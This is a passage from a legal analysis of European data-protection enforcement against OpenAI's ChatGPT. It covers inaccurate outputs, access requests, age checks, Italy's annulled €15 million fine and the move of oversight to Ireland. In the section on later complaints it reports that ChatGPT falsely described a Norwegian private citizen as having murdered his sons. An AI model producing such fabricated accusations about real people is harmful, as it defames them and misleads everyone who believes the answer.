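Some critics think these complaints rest on a misunderstanding. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* compares ChatGPT to a person who makes up a date when asked for someone's birthday. The article argues that nobody would call this a privacy violation or demand that the person permanently memorize the right date. ChatGPT likewise makes up an answer instead of looking up a record, so there is no record to correct.

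A false statement about a person is personal data even if ChatGPT has only just made it up, so the legal conclusion does not follow, although the description of the technology is broadly right. Even Hamburg's authority, which holds that a model stores no personal data, applies people's rights to a chatbot's outputs. The comparison with a private person who guesses a birthday in conversation also overlooks that the GDPR does not cover that person, while OpenAI runs a service that answers questions from the public. The taskforce accepted most of the technical premise but relied on the fact that users tend to believe ChatGPT's answers.

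The objection is stronger for remedies. A database entry needs correcting only once, but ChatGPT generates a new answer each time and may still make an error after giving a correct answer. OpenAI can filter outputs, retrain the model or add web search, but each of these only makes errors less likely. An authority would have to decide what chance of error is acceptable, and the taskforce did not suggest a threshold.

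OpenAI told the Garante that it tried to remove inaccurate information during training, taught its models to refuse requests for sensitive information about individuals, and let users report errors and ask for corrections. Chiara reports that the Garante nevertheless classified the inaccuracy as a continuing infringement in its November 2024 decision. Because the infringement was still going on when OpenAI came under a lead authority in February 2024, the Garante considered that it could no longer decide the point and sent the file to the DPC.

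### Later complaints

A Norwegian case involved a far more harmful error than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond in December 2020, that he had tried to kill a third, and that he was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025, sets out the exchange. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

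A neighbour who read the story would recognise Holmen from the true details and might then believe the rest. Holmen had written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. The group asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb acknowledged that this might make the same answer less likely. But the conversation still existed. A saved conversation is an ordinary record, so the argument that there is nothing to correct does not apply to it, and OpenAI can delete it without changing the model.

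In its complaint, noyb also makes the weaker argument that OpenAI's warning to users that output may not always be accurate is an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5(1)(d). The article requires every reasonable step, and a company can meet that standard and still make mistakes. The better argument is that OpenAI has to show which steps it took to stop its product from generating murder accusations against private individuals. No authority has ruled on either argument. The DPC had taken over as lead authority by 30 June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

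In Poland, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that OpenAI had not told him who was receiving content based on his personal data, whether its suppliers or people who asked ChatGPT about him. Article 19 requires a controller to pass corrections on to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. OpenAI cannot correct a false answer in this way if it does not know who read it.

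Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed at least one complaint about access to personal data. In June 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used in training, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. They were dissatisfied with the response. In October they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to the DPC in April 2024. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how the complaint was resolved.

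OpenAI supplied a copy of the personal data it held and explained that it trains on publicly available information. The complainant replied that access was still not easy enough and objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI then wrote that its training data are not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but acknowledged that this would not find everything about the complainant. It had searched for the complainant's email address and not found it. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

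The DPC asked the complainant to object if they were not satisfied, heard nothing more, and treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It closed the file on 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. It did not decide whether a search for an email address is an adequate answer to an access request. Such a search would miss the gardening-forum post about Peter Lang, which mentions his name and illness but no email address. Filtering future training data also does not change a model that OpenAI has already trained.

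### Children and age checks

The GDPR sets no general minimum age for using an online service. Article 8 applies only when a company offers such a service directly to children and relies on consent as its legal basis. In that case, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, though a country may lower this to as young as 13. Germany and Ireland have kept 16, France chose 15, and Italy and Spain chose 14. Below the national age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent has done so.

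OpenAI could argue that Article 8 did not apply to it, because it relied on its contract with users to provide the service and on legitimate interests for training. It must still give particular weight to children's interests in the balancing test for legitimate interests and, like every controller, take measures suited to the risks of its processing.

In March 2023 OpenAI's terms allowed users from 13 and required parental consent for those under 18, but OpenAI did not check users' ages at registration. When the Garante suspended its order in April, it required OpenAI to put an age gate in front of all users in Italy, which would turn minors away based on the age they declared. An age gate is quick to build, but a child can get past it by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI also had to submit a plan by the end of May for age verification that would keep out children under 13 and older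 minors without parental consent, and start carrying it out by 30 September.

OpenAI used Yoti, a British company, to verify users' ages. Users could have their age estimated from a selfie, scan an identity document or use a credit card. Chiara reports that the Garante sent OpenAI a further request for information about the system in October 2023, and that OpenAI provided an impact assessment and its contract with Yoti.

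The Garante's finding concerned the situation on 30 March 2023, before any of this existed. Under OpenAI's own terms, people between 13 and 18 were potential users whose contracts depended on a parent's consent, yet the company had no means of identifying them. The Garante found that this breached Article 24, which requires a controller to take appropriate measures and be able to demonstrate compliance. It also found a breach of Article 25(1), on data protection by design, because OpenAI had not built in safeguards for principles such as collecting no more data than necessary. The Garante had also alleged a breach of Article 8 when it opened formal proceedings in January 2024, but according to Chiara, the finding on age rests on the other two articles. The court annulled the whole decision, including this finding, in March 2026.

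Elsewhere the authorities did less about children. The German questionnaire had a heading on them, but the taskforce set out no view in its report on age checks, including how strict they should be.

Since January 2026 OpenAI has been introducing a different method, which estimates from how an account is used whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. The system can move an account to the teenage version of ChatGPT even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays active, and an adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by proving their age through the identity-verification company Persona, for example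 with a selfie. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that when the rollout began on 20 January, OpenAI planned to extend it to the EU within weeks.

Age prediction spares most adults from showing a document or their face, but OpenAI has to analyse everyone's habits, and this processing of personal data needs a legal basis. Correction also works in only one direction, because an adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to complain and a fifteen-year-old taken for an adult does not. One remedy is to treat users whose age is uncertain as minors. According to notes published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed programme, OpenAI presented that rule in April 2026 as part of a child-safety law it is drafting with the US organisation Common Sense Media. However, age prediction sorts accounts at 18, so it does not by itself meet the Garante's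 2023 demand to keep out children under 13.

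## The move to Ireland and the outcomes

OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd., on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT data breach and six days before the Garante's emergency order. On 15 February 2024, the DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's only establishment in the EU. That made the DPC OpenAI's lead authority, and the other authorities with open inquiries had to work out whether they could still finish them.

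### How a pending case changes hands

The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment during an investigation. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They listed several possible moments, including the arrival of a complaint, the start of an investigation, the launch of a formal procedure and the final decision. The board answered in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) that competence becomes fixed at the final decision.

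For a company from outside the EU, the change begins when it sets up an establishment there. PPC Land (2026), a marketing industry news site, explains that an establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements, so registering a subsidiary is not enough. The company has to prove that the establishment is genuine, and the EDPB expects authorities to check.

Once the company has done this, the authorities that were investigating it lose the power to decide and must transfer their pending cases to the authority in the country of establishment. That authority becomes the lead and continues the cases in cooperation with the others. The original authorities' earlier acts remain valid, and the lead authority can use the evidence they collected. If an authority has already issued a final decision in a case, the case stays with that authority.

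The EDPB chose this cut-off for practical reasons. Anyone can tell whether an authority has taken a final decision, so there is less risk that two authorities claim the same case or that none does. The new lead authority can also enforce its decision, because the company has an establishment on its territory. The board knew that companies might go forum shopping (moving to get a regulator they prefer), and it guarded against this by requiring the establishment to be real and lasting.

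The choice of cut-off was decisive for Italy. The Garante brought its charges against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland. If the EDPB had fixed competence at the launch of the formal procedure, the Garante would have kept the case.

### The Italian decision

The Garante continued its inquiry after 15 February. It heard OpenAI in Rome on 11 April 2024, adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It fined the company €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The maximum of 4% would have been about €38 million. OpenAI could have settled the matter by paying half the fine within sixty days.

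The Garante divided the fine into three parts. The largest, €9 million, was because OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training, had not adequately informed users and non-users, and had no age check, which the Garante treated as one course of conduct. It added €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, because OpenAI had not properly carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023, and €320,000 because the company had not notified it of the data breach.

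For the campaign, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given an interview to the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and the company had bought space in two newspapers, put up a web page and proposed an educational video. But the order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, which it had not done, and the Garante doubted that its plans for newspapers and television would reach enough people. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time. Decision no. 755 ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante would approve the content, which had to explain how people could object to the use of their data and have it erased.

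The data breach had already raised the question of which authority was responsible. OpenAI notified the DPC on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated OpenAI Ireland, and said it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the notification on to the Garante. The Garante replied that the DPC had not been the competent authority. It still counted the notification in OpenAI's favour, along with the small number of people (440) potentially affected in Italy.

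The Garante knew that OpenAI had acquired a lead authority before the decision, but it thought it had to transfer only the parts of the case where the infringement was still going on. Controllers normally have 72 hours to report a breach, so it considered OpenAI's failure to report one in March 2023 finished once that deadline passed. ChatGPT, however, could go on making false statements about people for as long as it was running. The Garante therefore kept the charges about conduct it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent the accuracy charge and other continuing matters to the DPC.

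The Garante relied on a sentence in Opinion 8/2019, in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ChatGPT taskforce used the same words in a footnote to its May 2024 report, where it wrote that authorities should transfer pending proceedings about such infringements to the lead authority. This gave the Garante's distinction some support six months before the Garante issued the fine, although a footnote in a report of preliminary views is not binding.

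### The Court of Rome's judgment

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the decision, and the full reasons became public on 28 May.

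The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted that the Garante lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024. But the court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, because the Garante had not yet taken a final decision.

The court found no legal basis for treating finished infringements differently. It reasoned that the EDPB, by writing "mainly", did not limit its opinion to continuing infringements. The board was describing where the problem arises most often, since a company is more likely to acquire an establishment during a long infringement. The court acknowledged that the opinion is soft law but regarded it as an authoritative guide to a question the GDPR leaves open.

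It also argued that the Garante's distinction would be hard to apply. It is not always clear whether an infringement has ended, so a court would have to examine the merits of a case to learn which authority could decide it. Several authorities might also each handle part of one investigation, as happened here when the Garante sent some matters to Dublin and kept the rest. OpenAI's second ground of appeal illustrates the difficulty, because the company argued that even the charges the Garante kept were about continuing infringements. The Garante itself had written that the main infringements ended on 30 March 2023 only because it stepped in.

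The Garante had also argued that the rules in force at the time of an infringement should determine who can punish it. The court replied that the rules had not changed, because the GDPR applied throughout, and that the only new fact was OpenAI's establishment in Ireland.

A national authority keeps some powers when a company's lead authority is in another country. It can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, or act if the lead authority declines the case. None of these exceptions applied to decision no. 755. An authority could still use Article 66 to issue an emergency order like Italy's of March 2023 against a company based in Ireland, but the order could last no more than three months.

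The court's reliance on two earlier rulings is less convincing. In both, Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, had based the Garante's power to act on the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a commentary by an Italian law firm, describes the court's judgment as part of a consistent line of case law. But OpenAI had no presence in Italy in January 2024 either, and the court accepted that the Garante could open a case against it then. The rulings therefore don't explain why the Garante lost its power in February.

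The court accepted OpenAI's first ground, so it did not examine the other nine. It did not decide whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis for training, informed people adequately, needed an age check or should have notified the Garante of the breach. It also left open whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from the day it released ChatGPT, and whether €15 million was a fair amount. Each side had to pay its own costs, since the questions were new and the court had not reached the merits. The ruling left the Garante with no findings of infringement against OpenAI. By contrast, a Luxembourg court that had annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon a few days earlier largely upheld the regulator's findings of infringement, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

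WSGR, the American law firm that represented OpenAI together with the Italian firm Chiomenti, announced that its client had won a landmark case. The firm did not mention that the court had ruled only on competence.

It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. In March 2026 it said it could not assess an appeal before seeing the court's reasons, and in June PPC Land wrote that the Garante might still go to the Court of Cassation. The press summary of Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), dated 2 July, mentions neither the judgment nor an appeal, but it mostly covers the previous year's work. In November the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment.

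### The other national inquiries and the taskforce

According to Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on GDPR infringements from ChatGPT's launch period (November 2022 to March 2023).

| Country | Opened or announced | Documented steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 March 2023 | Charges in January 2024; €15 million fine in November 2024 | Court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026; accuracy charge sent to the DPC |
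| Spain | 13 April 2023 | Preliminary proceedings on the AEPD's own initiative | No final decision published by March 2026 |
| France | 13 April 2023 | Procedure to examine five complaints | No final decision published by March 2026 |
| German states | April 2023 | First questionnaire in April 2023; second, with 79 questions, in October 2023 | No final decision published by March 2026 |
| Netherlands | 7 June 2023 | Letter asking OpenAI for clarification; one access complaint sent to the DPC in April 2024 | No final decision published by March 2026 |

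An authority that issued no decision may have closed its inquiry, transferred it to Ireland or kept it open. The Court of Rome wrote that other authorities had given up their competence in favour of the DPC and sent it their files. The court treated this as confirmation of its own reading of the rules and cited three documents submitted by OpenAI, but did not name the authorities.

The DPC is known to have taken over individual complaints from the Netherlands, Austria and Norway, but these transfers do not show what happened to any authority's own questions to OpenAI.

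ADVANT Nctm considers the other authorities' behaviour stronger evidence than any argument about the wording of the opinion. Their behaviour shows that they thought a transfer was appropriate in their cases. But it would weaken the Garante's distinction only if their files concerned infringements that had already ended, and the court did not describe the files' contents. Italy may also have been less isolated than the judgment suggests. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary, a representative of another country's authority said on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear imminently. No such decision had appeared by March 2026.

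The move to Ireland also changed the role of the ChatGPT taskforce, because the authorities can use the ordinary cooperation procedure for OpenAI's processing since February 2024. In February 2025 the EDPB extended the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general. It also decided to set up a quick response team to coordinate the authorities on urgent and sensitive matters.

### OpenAI and the Irish authority

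The DPC began dealing with OpenAI before it became the lead authority. It received the breach notification in March 2023 and sent the company questions on 13 April, the day the EDPB created the taskforce. OpenAI answered two weeks later.

The DPC has taken over complaints since February 2024. It closed the Dutch one by amicable resolution, without ruling on OpenAI's conduct, and noyb still listed the Norwegian one as pending in November 2026. The EDPB opinion on AI models that the DPC requested in 2024 contains no findings about any company.

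The DPC has got results from other AI developers without imposing fines. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the DPC persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plans to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards such as removing identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the DPC applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to a permanent suspension, and the case ended the following month.

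This approach is harder to apply to ChatGPT's launch. Meta had not yet started the training that the DPC asked it to pause, whereas OpenAI had trained its models and released ChatGPT long before the company came under Irish supervision. The DPC can negotiate about future training, but a pause would not settle whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022 and 2023.

### One decision-maker or a choice of regulator

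The DPC's power to settle that question is disputed. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the first detailed legal analysis of the judgment, argues that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. The court explained why the Garante had lost its competence, but not how the DPC could have gained competence over conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If the DPC has no such competence, nobody can now penalise OpenAI for that period.

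The two lawyers apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. Its operators have no EU establishment. If they set one up and obtained recognition a month before an authority issued a fine, the fine would be invalid and all the pending cases would end, even if the new lead authority could not punish the earlier conduct.

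ADVANT Nctm expects a less drastic result, in which the case file only passes to the DPC, which will presumably take up the Garante's charges. Opinion 8/2019 supports this view, because the EDPB said that a transferred proceeding continues and that the new lead authority can use the evidence already collected. It would be odd to hand over evidence about conduct that the new authority could not judge. However, the EDPB was mainly considering continuing infringements, where some of the conduct is likely to occur after the move. It is unclear from the opinion which authority can punish a company for missing a deadline in March 2023. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

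Even if the DPC can take over everything, companies gain some influence over who judges them. PPC Land calls the judgment a playbook for foreign providers, who could launch in the EU without an establishment, deal with the first emergency orders, and set up a subsidiary in a convenient country before any authority reaches a final decision. ADVANT Nctm gives companies similar advice, describing the choice of country and the speed of recognition as a strategic lever for managing risk.

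Critics worry about this partly because so many companies choose Ireland. According to PPC Land, the campaign group noyb says the state has received only 0.6% of the fines the DPC nominally issued against major companies. This is weaker evidence about the DPC's willingness to act than it seems, because billions of euros in fines are still under appeal.

OpenAI's timing only partly fits the critics' description. The company told the Garante that it was already preparing its Irish subsidiary when the data breach occurred, and it incorporated the subsidiary before the emergency order, so the incorporation cannot have been a response to that order. But the DPC's recognition, which moved the case to Ireland, came almost eleven months later, after the Garante had brought charges. The judgment does not explain the delay.

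A company that has no establishment in the EU remains exposed to action by every national data-protection authority. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000 for failings that included poor information to users and weak protection of minors, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported. The company was also late in appointing an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies that offer services in the EU from outside it.

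There is still a good case for a single decision-maker. OpenAI trained the same models for all its European users, and without a lead authority it could have faced contradictory rulings from different countries and German states. Under the one-stop-shop, the other authorities can still influence the decision. When the DPC proposed a fine for WhatsApp over transparency, other authorities objected, and the EDPB required a substantially higher one. But other authorities can object only after the lead authority has written a draft decision.
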